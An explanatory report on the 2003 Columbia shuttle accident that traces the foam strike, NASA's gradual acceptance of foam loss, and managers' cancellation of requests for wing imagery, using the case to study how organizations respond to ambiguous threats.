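# The Columbia foam strike and how organizations respond to ambiguous threats

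## The accident and the idea of an ambiguous threat

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was damage from the launch on 16 January, when a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA engineers found the strike on film the next day. Some of them asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request and treated any damage as something to repair after landing.

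Management researchers have since used the case to study how organizations respond to early warnings whose meaning is still unclear. Companies that see early, unproven signs of dangerous behavior in their AI models now face the same problem.

Most of what outsiders know about the flight comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The Board had thirteen members and more than 120 staff, and worked for nearly seven months.

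### The flight in outline

Columbia lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 10:39 a.m. on a sixteen-day science mission, the 113th flight of the shuttle program. The foam came loose 81.7 seconds later, at about 65,600 feet, and hit the wing two tenths of a second after that. Nobody aboard or on the ground noticed at the time. The crew worked in shifts around the clock and met all the mission's objectives. On the eighth day, Mission Control e-mailed the commander and the pilot about the strike, attached a video clip, and added that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

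On 1 February the crew fired the engines at 8:15 a.m. to begin the descent, and Columbia entered the upper atmosphere at 8:44. Four and a half minutes later, a strain sensor behind the front edge of the left wing gave the first abnormal reading. That reading went only to an onboard recorder, which searchers later found in Texas. Mission Control saw nothing unusual until 8:54, when four temperature sensors in the left wing stopped sending readings within seconds of one another. The commander's last transmission broke off mid-word at 8:59:32. Forty-six seconds later, people on the ground filmed the shuttle breaking apart.

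Flight controllers had about five minutes between their first sign of trouble and the loss of contact, and Columbia was already well into its descent. Any useful decision about the wing had to come during the sixteen days before the descent.

### Foam, tiles and wing panels

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew), two solid-fuel boosters, and a large external tank. The tank fed liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen to the orbiter's engines. Both liquids are very cold, the hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit, so the manufacturer covered the tank with about an inch of foam to keep them from boiling and prevent ice from forming on the outside. A pair of struts called the bipod connected the tank to the orbiter near its nose. Workers sprayed foam by hand over the fittings where the struts met the tank, let it dry, and shaved it into ramps.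 The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp.

This foam weighs about 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, and the Board later chose a 1.67-pound block to stand in for the missing piece. Something so light could break a wing because the wing ran into it at about 545 miles per hour. The foam was moving with the shuttle at 1,568 miles per hour when it came loose. Light objects lose speed very quickly in air, and within about a sixth of a second the foam had slowed to roughly 1,022 miles per hour, while the shuttle had not slowed.

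The orbiter's frame was aluminum, and designers had to keep the aluminum in the wing below 350 degrees Fahrenheit. Silica tiles that were 90 percent air by volume covered most of the underside. The front edges of the wings got hotter than the tiles could withstand, so they were made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels, a hard material formed from layers of graphite cloth. Each wing had 22 of these panels, and the Board concluded that the foam hit the lower half of panel 8 or very near it. The original design required the panels to have essentially no resistance to impact. The designers had assumed that neither ice nor debris would threaten the front of the wing during launch.

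A hole in an RCC panel does no harm in orbit because there is practically no air to flow through it. During re-entry, however, the orbiter must use the atmosphere to slow down from its orbital speed of 17,500 miles per hour, and this braking generates heat. Shock waves from the nose and wing cross near panel 9, where the air can reach 10,000 degrees. A thin layer of cooler air along the surface keeps the panel at around 3,000 degrees, which RCC can withstand.

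On Columbia, air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees entered the cavity behind the panel through the hole, widened the breach, and melted through the aluminum beam that held the panels. Then it began to destroy the wing from inside. The orbiter's control system held it on course for several more minutes, until the thickening air put more force on the wing than the wing could carry. This part of the wing could tolerate little damage. An analysis made before the accident had predicted that an orbiter could survive a quarter-inch hole in the lower surface of panels 8 to 10.

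### Two teams and three labels

Two groups handled the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit. One was the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, whose managers decided how to handle problems that arose in flight. It was supposed to meet every day. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a teaching case that takes its facts from the Board's report, it met five times in sixteen days.

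The Debris Assessment Team did the engineering analysis. Its members came from NASA, Boeing, and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran day-to-day shuttle operations. Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led it together. The team began to form on 17 January and held its first formal meeting on the 21st. NASA's procedures called for engineers working on a problem of this kind to become a "Tiger Team," with fixed duties and a direct line to the shuttle program's managers. Nobody gave the group that status, and the Board found that it worked in "a kind of organizational limbo." Its only guidance was that managers expected its results by 24 January.

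NASA classified events as *in-family* or *out-of-family*. An in-family event was one the program had encountered before, analyzed and understood. An out-of-family event fell outside the expected range or was new to the program, and it called for formal analysis by NASA and contractor engineers together. United Space Alliance engineers classified the Columbia strike as out-of-family on the day they learned of it.

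A third label, *safety-of-flight issue*, meant a problem that could destroy the vehicle or kill its crew. Lesser problems could wait for the "turnaround," the maintenance between flights. Managers were supposed to declare that a problem was not a safety-of-flight issue only if they could say that the threat was "known and understood" and harmless.

That definition is stricter than it looks. It requires a manager to know that there is no danger, so one who is unsure whether a threat is real cannot properly use the label. The familiarity labels also have a gap, because a program can see an event many times, come to regard it as in-family, and still be wrong about what it can do. NASA's definition guarded against this by requiring analysis and understanding as well as experience, but experience is by far the easiest of the three to show.

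### What makes a threat ambiguous

The word "ambiguous" entered discussion of the Columbia case largely through management scholars, among them Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. Miller, in *Ambiguous Threats*, an account of a workshop Edmondson led on the case, describes such a threat as one that "might or might not cause serious harm" and contrasts it with an obvious and immediate risk. Park, Tangirala and colleagues, in *Unnoticed Problems and Overlooked Opportunities*, use the term for problems that are hard to categorize or predict and could do great damage to an organization. The two descriptions are related, because people who cannot tell how bad a problem is will usually also have trouble categorizing it. At NASA, a problem's category determined who worked on it and with what authority.

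In this report, an ambiguous threat is a sign that may or may not point to serious harm, and the available evidence cannot settle which. This definition excludes the general risk of disaster that every launch carried, because a general risk is not a sign of anything. It also excludes signs whose meaning someone can quickly look up, because they do not stay ambiguous for long.

A fire alarm is a clear signal, even though many alarms are false, because everyone has agreed beforehand how to respond. People leave the building and someone checks, which takes perhaps half an hour. Nobody has to argue first that there really is a fire. An ambiguous threat has no agreed response, so the people who notice the sign may have to persuade others that it deserves one when their evidence is weakest. Researchers distinguish organizations that then look for reassurance from organizations that investigate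 as if the danger might be real.

### What engineers knew on the second day

At 9:30 a.m. on 17 January, engineers from the Intercenter Photo Working Group, which examined the pictures of every launch, noticed the strike while reviewing the launch video. Colleagues in Florida found it on sharper film within the hour. A large piece of debris had come from the area of the left bipod, hit the left wing at high speed and broken into a shower of fragments. None of the fragments seemed to pass over the top of the wing, so the analysts concluded that the debris had struck below the front edge. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb.

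NASA's cameras did not show exactly where the foam had struck or what damage it had done. There were a dozen camera sites around the launch area, but only five were meant to follow the shuttle until it passed out of view, and two of those missed the strike. Of the other three, one lost track of Columbia, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one showed only the upper side of the wing. The exact spot mattered a great deal because the area where the foam might have landed included both tiles and reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels. Orbiters had come home many times with gouged tiles, but no RCC panel had ever been completely penetrated.

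Over the weekend, Boeing engineers estimated that the piece of foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and that it had struck at about 511 miles per hour. The Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. Its report is inconsistent about when the first measurements were made. One chapter dates a set of size and speed figures to 17 January, the day after launch, but another credits the same figures to a team that worked after the accident. It is therefore unclear whether engineers knew more on 17 January than that the piece was large and fast.

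By that afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, opinion was divided, and the film was consistent with either view. The photo analysts feared damage that the cameras had not captured, and their chairman asked for pictures from orbit. Michael Stoner, the United Space Alliance manager responsible for the orbiter's heat protection, wrote to colleagues that RCC was "extremely resilient to impact type damage" and that the piece had not looked big enough to be a serious threat. A manager on the engineering desk that supported the flight noted in the log that there was "no rush on this issue."

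Between 10:30 and 11:00 that morning, an hour or so after the first engineers noticed the strike, an object drifted slowly away from Columbia. Military radars tracked it for three days, until it fell back into the atmosphere, but the Air Force discovered it only when it reviewed its tracking data after the accident. Analysts then compared the radar record with 31 materials from the orbiter's exterior and payload bay, and with computer predictions for other parts. Only a fragment of an RCC panel, at least 140 square inches in area, matched. The Board did not positively identify the object. Still, the match suggests that evidence of a broken panel was in a government database while the engineers were still trying to work out where the foam had hit.

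The Board found that, despite the poor pictures, the information available about the impact during the mission was adequate to determine its effect on both the tiles and the RCC. The threat was still ambiguous on 17 January, because nobody had yet worked out the foam's size and speed or tested what a piece that big would do to a panel. The finding concerns what engineers could have worked out from the data about the foam, given the right tools and a good knowledge of how RCC breaks. The Board itself needed months of work and a program of impact tests to reach its answer. But the finding does rule out the idea that the uncertainty was fixed and that people on the ground could only accept it.

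The Columbia accident raises the wider question of whether investigating unclear signs early is generally worthwhile. The flight record and the physical tests are mainly evidence about the accident itself. The sources on the wider question are experiments, surveys, trials in hospitals and at NASA, AI developers' reports of their own conduct, and theories that researchers built from the Columbia case. One disaster is not enough to answer it, because investigators who start from the wreckage already know which sign mattered, and they have no comparable record of how much effort it would have taken to investigate all the signs that came to nothing, including the foam strikes on dozens of earlier flights that landed safely.

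## How foam loss came to be accepted before 2003

NASA's original specification for the shuttle ruled out foam strikes by requiring that the external tank shed no debris from its critical zone, apart from the small amount that heating normally wears away. The tiles and RCC panels therefore had to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds. The foam that hit Columbia carried about 16,600 foot-pounds of energy, based on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's figures for its weight and speed.

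The first shuttle flight, in April 1981, violated the requirement. Columbia returned with so much debris damage that technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had "a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight" if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

Foam continued to come off the tank. Photographs show it on 65 of the 79 missions for which the Board had usable pictures, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. Before the first launch, NASA had already budgeted for replacing tiles, so foam damage looked like more of the maintenance it had planned for.

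### Seven losses from one ramp

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, and the Board looked for every known case. (NASA's flight numbers did not always follow launch order. Columbia's last flight was STS-107, but it launched after STS-113.)

| Flight | Launch | Foam missing | Damage | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Tile damage | In-Flight Anomaly; managers closed it after tile repairs |
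| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of an area up to 28 inches wide | 111 hits on the underside, 13 of them an inch or more | In-Flight Anomaly; engineers added vent holes |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Tile gouge of 9 by 4.5 by 0.5 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed under different labels |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | 290 hits, 16 of them over an inch | NASA missed the loss until 2003 |
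| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | – | NASA missed the loss until 2003 |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Gouge in a booster's insulation | An "action" to find the cause |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | About 1.67 pounds | Breach in the left wing | In-Flight Anomaly |

Before the next launch, a named NASA organization had to resolve any problem formally classified as an *In-Flight Anomaly* or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. After STS-7, managers treated the tile repairs as the resolution, and their paperwork for the next launch did not mention correcting the foam loss. After STS-32R, engineers thought trapped gas had blown the foam off, so they poked small holes to let the gas escape. Experiments for the Board later suggested that other mechanisms might be responsible.

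STS-50 suffered the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The office responsible for fitting the shuttle's parts together closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk." The External Tank Project closed a separate anomaly, saying foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue." These labels contradict each other under NASA's definitions. An *accepted risk* was a real threat that managers understood, could not completely eliminate, thought unlikely to recur, and chose to tolerate, whereas a problem labeled not a safety-of-flight issue was one that posed no threat.

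The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. If the other flights were similar, it lost foam on about eleven of the program's 113 flights, and NASA had noticed four of those losses before Columbia's last launch. Columbia flew five of the seven known cases, which at first made some investigators suspect that NASA had missed an obvious trend. They later attributed the high count to Columbia having carried a tank camera for longer than most of the other orbiters had.

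NASA's handling of other foam losses also became looser. In March 1992, it launched a mission, STS-45, for the first time without closing the foam anomaly from an earlier flight. After STS-87 in 1997, inspectors counted 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch, and classified the damage as out-of-family. Over nine flights, engineers changed the foam on the part of the tank responsible. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level," which the Board noted was roughly the level before STS-87. By then they were comparing foam loss with the usual amount, although the specification allowed none.

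### STS-112 and the decision to keep flying

Atlantis launched on STS-112 on 7 October 2002. Thirty-three seconds into the flight, a piece of the left bipod ramp struck the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and tore a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation.

The photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew of. A panel of managers chaired by Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle program, rejected the recommendation. Linda Ham, who would chair the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, attended. The panel instead gave the External Tank Project a less strict "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's mission.

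The Board thought the schedule had influenced this decision. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss its target date for launching a new section of the station.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, the External Tank Project manager, argued for flying. He stated in his slides that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that no orbiter had suffered safety-of-flight damage from it in 112 flights, including three with known bipod foam loss. He added that the bipod ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, that experienced workers had built it, and that the chance of losing foam was the same as before. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk."

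The design had in fact changed. Most of the other points were true but irrelevant, since the chance of foam loss could be unchanged and still be too high. The slides contained no estimate of what a large piece would do to a wing.

NASA's headquarters safety office also presented an estimate of a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area again. It had counted losses over 61 flights, which did not include STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50, and had treated both ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. The figure probably came from one loss among 122 ramps, or 0.8 percent. The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand."

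People at the review objected to the slides. Paul Shack, a NASA engineering manager, recalled that the tank project's presenters were "severely wire brushed" for stating that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, asked for a hazard assessment. The participants eventually agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk and signed the certificate for launch.

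That label was more accurate because it implied that foam could do harm, but it still did not fit. Foam loss recurred constantly, and the project still had an open assignment to find the cause, so nobody could call the threat understood or unlikely to recur. The new label also changed nothing in practice. Engineers did not change the tank for either of the next two flights or update the 1992 hazard report on debris. STS-113 launched at night, and cameras got no pictures of the ramp. The readiness review documents for Columbia's flight did not mention STS-112, and the rules did not require them to, because the loss was classified only as an "action."

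Ham came back to these slides on 21 January 2003, five days after Columbia's launch. She asked for the reasoning behind the earlier decision, read it, and wrote to Dittemore that the rationale "was lousy then and still is." He replied that it was "worth looking at again."

At a NASA press conference that July, Ham said she had hoped to find a calculation showing that even the largest piece of bipod foam lacked the energy to hurt the orbiter, but there was none. She said that, in hindsight, NASA should have done that work at the STS-113 review. The Board instead took her e-mail as a sign that she was already worrying about whether the next mission could launch on time. Her remarks in that day's meeting fit the Board's reading better, since she said that foam was not really "a factor during the flight." On either reading, she saw that the written argument was bad, but the program went on believing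 that foam was harmless.

### What 112 safe flights can show

Smelser's most persuasive point was the number 112. Suppose that every flight has the same independent chance *p* of a disaster caused by foam. The chance of *n* flights in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this expression equal to 0.05. Any higher risk would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 112 flights, the upper bound is 0.027, or about 1 in 37 per flight. (The count was slightly generous, because Challenger's last flight never reached re-entry, but leaving that flight out hardly changes the result.)

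The real risk could have been far lower than this bound. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, whose study the Board describes, estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed some 40 percent of that risk to debris. But 112 safe flights are consistent with both the bound and this estimate. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the program would have had about one chance in three of completing 112 flights safely.

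The calculation also assumes that the flights repeated the same trial, but the strikes varied greatly in size. Calvin Schomburg, whom shuttle managers regarded as an expert on tiles, wrote during Columbia's flight that foam damage was "a pure kinetic problem," meaning that it depended on the size and speed of the piece. Foam usually came off in popcorn-sized bits, so a hundred flights with strikes of that size provide very little evidence about the damage from a piece weighing more than a pound.

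The flights with known bipod losses are a better comparison, and Smelser's slides listed three. The 3/*n* shortcut does not work for so few flights, but the full formula gives an upper bound of 63 percent per loss. Even a bipod loss could be small. At the foam's usual density, the STS-112 piece weighed about a third of a pound, a fifth as much as the block the Board used to represent Columbia's foam, and it hit a booster instead of the wing. Predicting the damage from large strikes based on small ones requires analysis and tests of how damage increases with size and speed.

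### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how an organization can talk itself into this kind of confidence, a process she called *normalization of deviance*. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of a booster, had failed to hold back hot gas. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct, but she concluded from NASA's records that its managers had consistently followed their own decision procedures.

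Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, considers the first acceptance of damage the critical one. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, they analyzed it as a possible danger and decided that it was safe to fly because a second ring would hold if the first one failed. The shuttle flew again, and that decision became a precedent. When more damage appeared, they could compare it with what they had already accepted, and they accepted a little more each time. Each decision looked reasonable by itself, and the people making them did not notice how much more damage they had come to accept.

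The pattern of evidence made this drift hard to see. Engineers would trace damage to something like a piece of lint on a ring, fix the problem, and then see several flights without trouble. The worst erosion up to that point came in January 1985, after three unusually cold nights, but engineers thought such weather was unlikely to return and did not hurry to collect temperature data. By the middle of 1985, the rings were eroding on every flight. This reassured engineers, because they had predicted that their new way of positioning the rings would cause more erosion.

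Engineers sometimes learn that a part tolerates more than its designers assumed, and they can then rightly accept the deviation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA lacked the understanding to do so for either O-rings or foam, because its engineers knew what was happening but "never understood why."

The Board saw other parallels between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In both cases NASA accepted the first violation of the design and then treated later ones as proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Engineers examined incidents one at a time, and managers moved the problem into less serious categories. Each accident also followed an unusually bad incident that analysts had explained away as unlikely to recur. For Challenger it was the cold launch of January 1985, and for Columbia it was STS-112. The Board cites a 1999 review team that had already criticized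 the shuttle program for using past success to justify accepting more risk.

NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, when a fault could clearly destroy a shuttle. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the schedule left no time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA would not pay for research into whether foam was dangerous until someone had shown that it was. The readiness reviews did not correct this, because senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information.

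The two histories also differ in that booster engineers documented their growing concern before Challenger, while the Board found no similar record for foam. Vaughan's agreement with the Board is not independent support for the comparison, since she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer.

NASA staff wrote most of these documents before they knew how Columbia's flight would end, so the documents are good evidence of how the official belief formed, but they can't establish whether a different belief would have saved the crew. The Board wrote only that if managers had treated the foam loss on STS-112 as a more serious threat, they "might have responded differently" to the strike on Columbia, or Columbia might not have launched at all.

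On an earlier mission, STS-27R in December 1988, NASA took a strike seriously. Debris, most likely from a booster's nose cap, hit Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. The next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm, and the commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, had the video sent to the ground. Engineers were still surprised to find 707 dings and a missing tile after landing. The tile had covered a thick aluminum plate, and Gibson later told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

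## The requests for pictures during the flight

During Columbia's flight, NASA and contractor staff asked three times for the Defense Department to photograph the left wing, which it could do while the shuttle was in orbit. On 22 January 2003, NASA asked the military to prepare to take the pictures but withdrew the request within 90 minutes, and nobody ever took them.

The main source on these requests is *Decision-making during the flight*, part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report. It reconstructs the mission from e-mails, console logs, meeting transcripts and interviews. The e-mails and logs show what each person knew at the time. The interviews are weaker evidence of motives because they took place after seven people had died, when everyone involved had reason to justify themselves. For the crucial 90 minutes, the Board gives only a sequence of events that "likely occurred."

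### From the second day to the sixth

Bob Page, who chaired the group of photo analysts, made the first request for pictures on 17 January, the day his group found the strike on film. Nobody had analyzed the damage yet, but Page expected that whoever did would need better pictures. He asked Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's manager for launch integration at Kennedy Space Center. Hale was a good choice because he held a Top Secret clearance and had learned how to request military pictures when he was a flight director. He agreed to look into it.

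According to the Board's chronology, Hale did not call the military until 22 January, five days later. NASA's teaching case draws on the Board's report but dates his action to 20 January. Neither account explains the delay, but a holiday weekend fell in between.

Managers had already formed a view of the strike by the afternoon of the 17th. Bill Reeves, a senior manager at United Space Alliance, met Ralph Roe, head of the shuttle program's vehicle engineering office. Reeves then told the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering desk that supported the flight, that the contractors would not work on the strike over the weekend. One of his reasons was that the RCC panels were tough. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. At Kennedy, according to the log, tile engineers who had come to review the films were "turned away".

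On Sunday 19 January, Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed a manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston to ask whether anyone was arranging for the crew to inspect the wing. He never got an answer. The Board counted this as one of eight "missed opportunities" to take a step that might have revealed the damage.

After meeting informally on Monday, a public holiday, the team's members wanted pictures. They still did not know where the foam had hit, and they were concerned about the seal around the left landing gear door. That morning, a manager in the Mission Evaluation Room logged that the foam seemed similar in size to the piece lost on STS-112. The Board interpreted this as an early attempt to treat the strike as nearly in-family. But the earlier piece had hit a booster rather than the orbiter, and managers did not examine that difference.

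The Mission Management Team's first recorded discussion of the strike took place on Tuesday 21 January. The team first dealt with an orbiter 150 pounds too heavy for landing, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. When it turned to the strike, Linda Ham asked mainly about the reasoning NASA had used to keep flying after earlier foam losses. Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle program's systems integration office, said engineers were eager to see the crew's film of the external tank once the shuttle landed.

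Astronaut David Brown had filmed the tank as it fell away and had already sent 35 seconds of video to the ground, but the bipod area had turned out of view in that clip. The Board concluded from the way NASA trained its crews to film the tank that Brown had more footage, but nobody asked him for it. More footage could not have shown the wing, but it might have confirmed that a large piece of foam was missing. This is one of the most telling missed opportunities because asking him required no military help and no change to the flight plan.

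### Two more requests on 21 January

Some members of the Debris Assessment Team worked for Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance. He phoned Austin on their behalf and asked what it would take to get pictures of Columbia in orbit. Austin phoned a Defense Department office that supported human spaceflight and stressed that he was only gathering information. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Lee, who took the call, understood it as a request and wrote the next morning that his office was working on it.

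That afternoon the Debris Assessment Team held its first formal meeting. After two hours every member supported asking for outside pictures, and the team gave Rocha the job. At 4:41 p.m. he e-mailed Paul Shack, who managed shuttle engineering in Johnson's Engineering Directorate. Rocha wrote that without better pictures, the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible," and the team would have no way to narrow them down. He asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for help from an outside agency, as it had in the early 1980s when tiles were missing. He also listed several ways to change the re-entry if the wing was damaged.

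Rocha sent this request through the wrong channel. During a flight, a request for pictures normally went from the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team, and then to the Flight Dynamics Officer in Mission Control, who submitted it to the military. Rocha's team went through the Engineering Directorate instead, largely because managers from the normal channel had been so little involved in its work. As a result, shuttle managers thought the engineers would merely like to have the pictures, and did not realize that the flight might depend on them.

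| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, for the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, launch integration | Hale called the military on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, for his employees on the Debris Assessment Team | Lambert Austin, systems integration | Austin called the Defense Department the same day |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the whole Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, Engineering Directorate | Shack told Rocha on 22 January that the program was not asking for pictures |

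The managers who called the military were helping someone else and described their calls as preliminary. Rocha made the only formal request from the people analyzing the damage, and he sent it to a manager outside the shuttle program.

### Ninety minutes on 22 January

On Wednesday morning Hale phoned a Defense Department representative at Kennedy and asked that the military start planning to photograph Columbia. The representative was not the official contact for such requests, and Hale had not asked for Ham's permission. Within an hour the request had reached U.S. Strategic Command in Colorado, where planners began identifying equipment that could take the pictures. Hale also tried to make the request official by phoning Phil Engelauf, a senior manager of the flight directors, and asking him to have the Flight Dynamics Officer submit it. Engelauf began to arrange this.

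Austin then phoned Ham and told her what he and Hale had done. In the Board's reconstruction, Ham asked who wanted the pictures, and Austin told her about White's call. She then phoned Roe; Loren Shriver, a deputy program manager at United Space Alliance; and the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room. She asked them and Engelauf whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They all replied that they had not requested any, knew of no official request and could not identify a requirement.

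At 8:30 a.m. NASA's liaison officer told Strategic Command to stop work on the request for pictures. The officer said NASA had found its own resources and no longer needed help, but NASA took no pictures itself.

Ham also objected that turning Columbia to make the wing visible would interrupt science experiments and affect the schedule. According to notes the Board obtained, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it." She and other Shuttle managers also said that earlier pictures had not been very sharp. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked how good new pictures would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the flight's operational chain of command held the clearance needed to know what the military's best equipment could do. Hale had a Top Secret clearance, but the Board evidently did not count him as part of that chain.

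Ham checked with managers who could have authorized a request for pictures, but she never asked the engineers on the Debris Assessment Team, who might need them. She has said publicly that she did not know the team wanted pictures, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites no document showing otherwise. But White had called because of concerns from people on that team, so if Austin explained the call fully, Ham had a strong clue. The Board wrote that managers asked "Who's requesting the photos?" when they should have assessed whether the photos were worth having.

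At 11:45 a.m. Shack e-mailed Rocha that Roe's office was "not requesting any outside imaging help." Team members who heard of the decision thought managers had considered their request and rejected it. Managers had actually stopped the calls made by Hale and Austin, which stemmed partly from the photo analysts' request of 17 January. The decision was partly an answer to the team, because White's call had passed on some members' wishes. But the Board found that managers had not intended it as a direct or final answer to the team, and the team never realized this.

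Later that morning, after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and Roe whether NASA could say that any foam from the tank was too light to cause safety-of-flight damage. Roe doubted that anyone could make such a general statement. Austin replied "NO" and explained that foam could cause the loss of part of the orbiter's structure during re-entry. He listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, the tile specialist whom managers trusted, agreed that a big enough piece could lead to the loss of the crew, although he expected only a few damaged tiles this time.

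By Wednesday afternoon, senior managers had it in writing that the danger depended on the foam's size and speed and on where it had hit. Pictures might have shown where it hit, but nobody reopened the request. The Board wrote that the key managers were "asking the right question and admitting the danger." Their e-mails show that they knew foam could destroy an orbiter, so ignorance of that danger does not explain the refusal.

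### The "mandatory need" trap

A United Space Alliance manager had told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that the program would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need" for them. She put this on the agenda for the team's second meeting, on Wednesday afternoon. Nobody had told the team what counted as a mandatory need. When the Board later asked members what the phrase meant, most shrugged.

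The engineers thought the need for pictures was obvious, since the strike was outside NASA's experience and they could not reliably predict the damage without seeing it. But they could not point to a requirement for them and concluded that they could not meet the standard.

To justify the pictures, the engineers had to show that the strike had put Columbia in danger. To show that, they had to know where the foam had hit and how much damage it had done, which they could learn only from pictures. Trish Petite, Roe's deputy, had used the same circular reasoning that morning when she advised waiting for the results of the damage analysis before asking for pictures. The engineers wanted the pictures to make that analysis reliable.

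The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this as an inversion of the burden of proof. NASA's engineers normally had to prove that a situation was safe, but here they had to prove that it was unsafe. The difference matters most when the evidence is too poor to prove either, because doubt is then a reason to investigate under the normal rule, while under the inverted rule the flight goes on as planned. The Board suggested that a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody could have proved that from the launch film, and this would have been a reason to get pictures.

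Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster motors, had faced the same demand the night before Challenger's last launch in 1986. They recommended a delay because the forecast was colder than anything in their experience. NASA managers challenged them to support the recommendation with data. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later said, "I had no data to quantify it." Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The Board noted that the engineers in both cases did have one important fact, that the situation was outside past experience. NASA's out-of-family label was meant to ensure that such situations were taken seriously.

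A fairer test would have weighed the effort of getting the pictures against what they could change. Even when nobody is sure there is damage, pictures are worth getting if serious damage is a realistic possibility and people would act differently on finding it. The engineers could have shown that serious damage was a realistic possibility, but both Ham and Schomburg believed that nobody could do anything about such damage. NASA examined that belief only after the accident. If it had been true, even pictures that proved the danger would not have helped this crew, so the belief may have done as much to block the request as the demand for a mandatory need.

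### How the request died

After Wednesday's meeting, Rocha read Shack's e-mail and phoned him to ask whether Frank Benz, the director of engineering at Johnson, knew about the request. He then drafted an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)." In it he warned that severe tile damage in a critical place could create grave hazards, and he reminded readers of the NASA safety posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so."

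Rocha printed the draft and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the Board that he did not want to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with Shack, and he would defer to management's judgment.

This e-mail's specific warnings were about the tiles, the landing gear and the structure under the tiles, but the foam had broken an RCC panel. However, Rocha had included the panels in a list of critical locations he e-mailed to managers that same morning, and pictures taken to check the tiles might also have shown the panel.

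On Thursday 23 January, Barbara Conte, who worked in the directorate that ran Mission Control, phoned Rocha to discuss what pictures were possible and asked if he wanted her to pursue a request through her own channels. Those channels were much closer to the official route that the team had bypassed two days earlier. Rocha declined because shuttle managers would still have to support the request, and he did not think the team could change their minds without definitive data. He was now applying the managers' standard himself, so they did not have to refuse the request.

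Conte and a colleague raised his concern anyway with Leroy Cain, the flight director for re-entry. Cain checked with Engelauf, a manager who had helped trace the earlier request the day before and had been involved in shutting it down. Cain then wrote to colleagues that the program had said no when asked directly, and that he considered the matter "a dead issue."

The same day, a NASA liaison officer thanked Strategic Command for its quick response and asked it to help NASA keep to official channels. The officer also asked it not to spend resources on future requests until someone had confirmed them, and said Columbia was in excellent shape. Mission Control sent the crew a reassuring e-mail about the strike that day, mainly so that a reporter's question about it would not surprise them.

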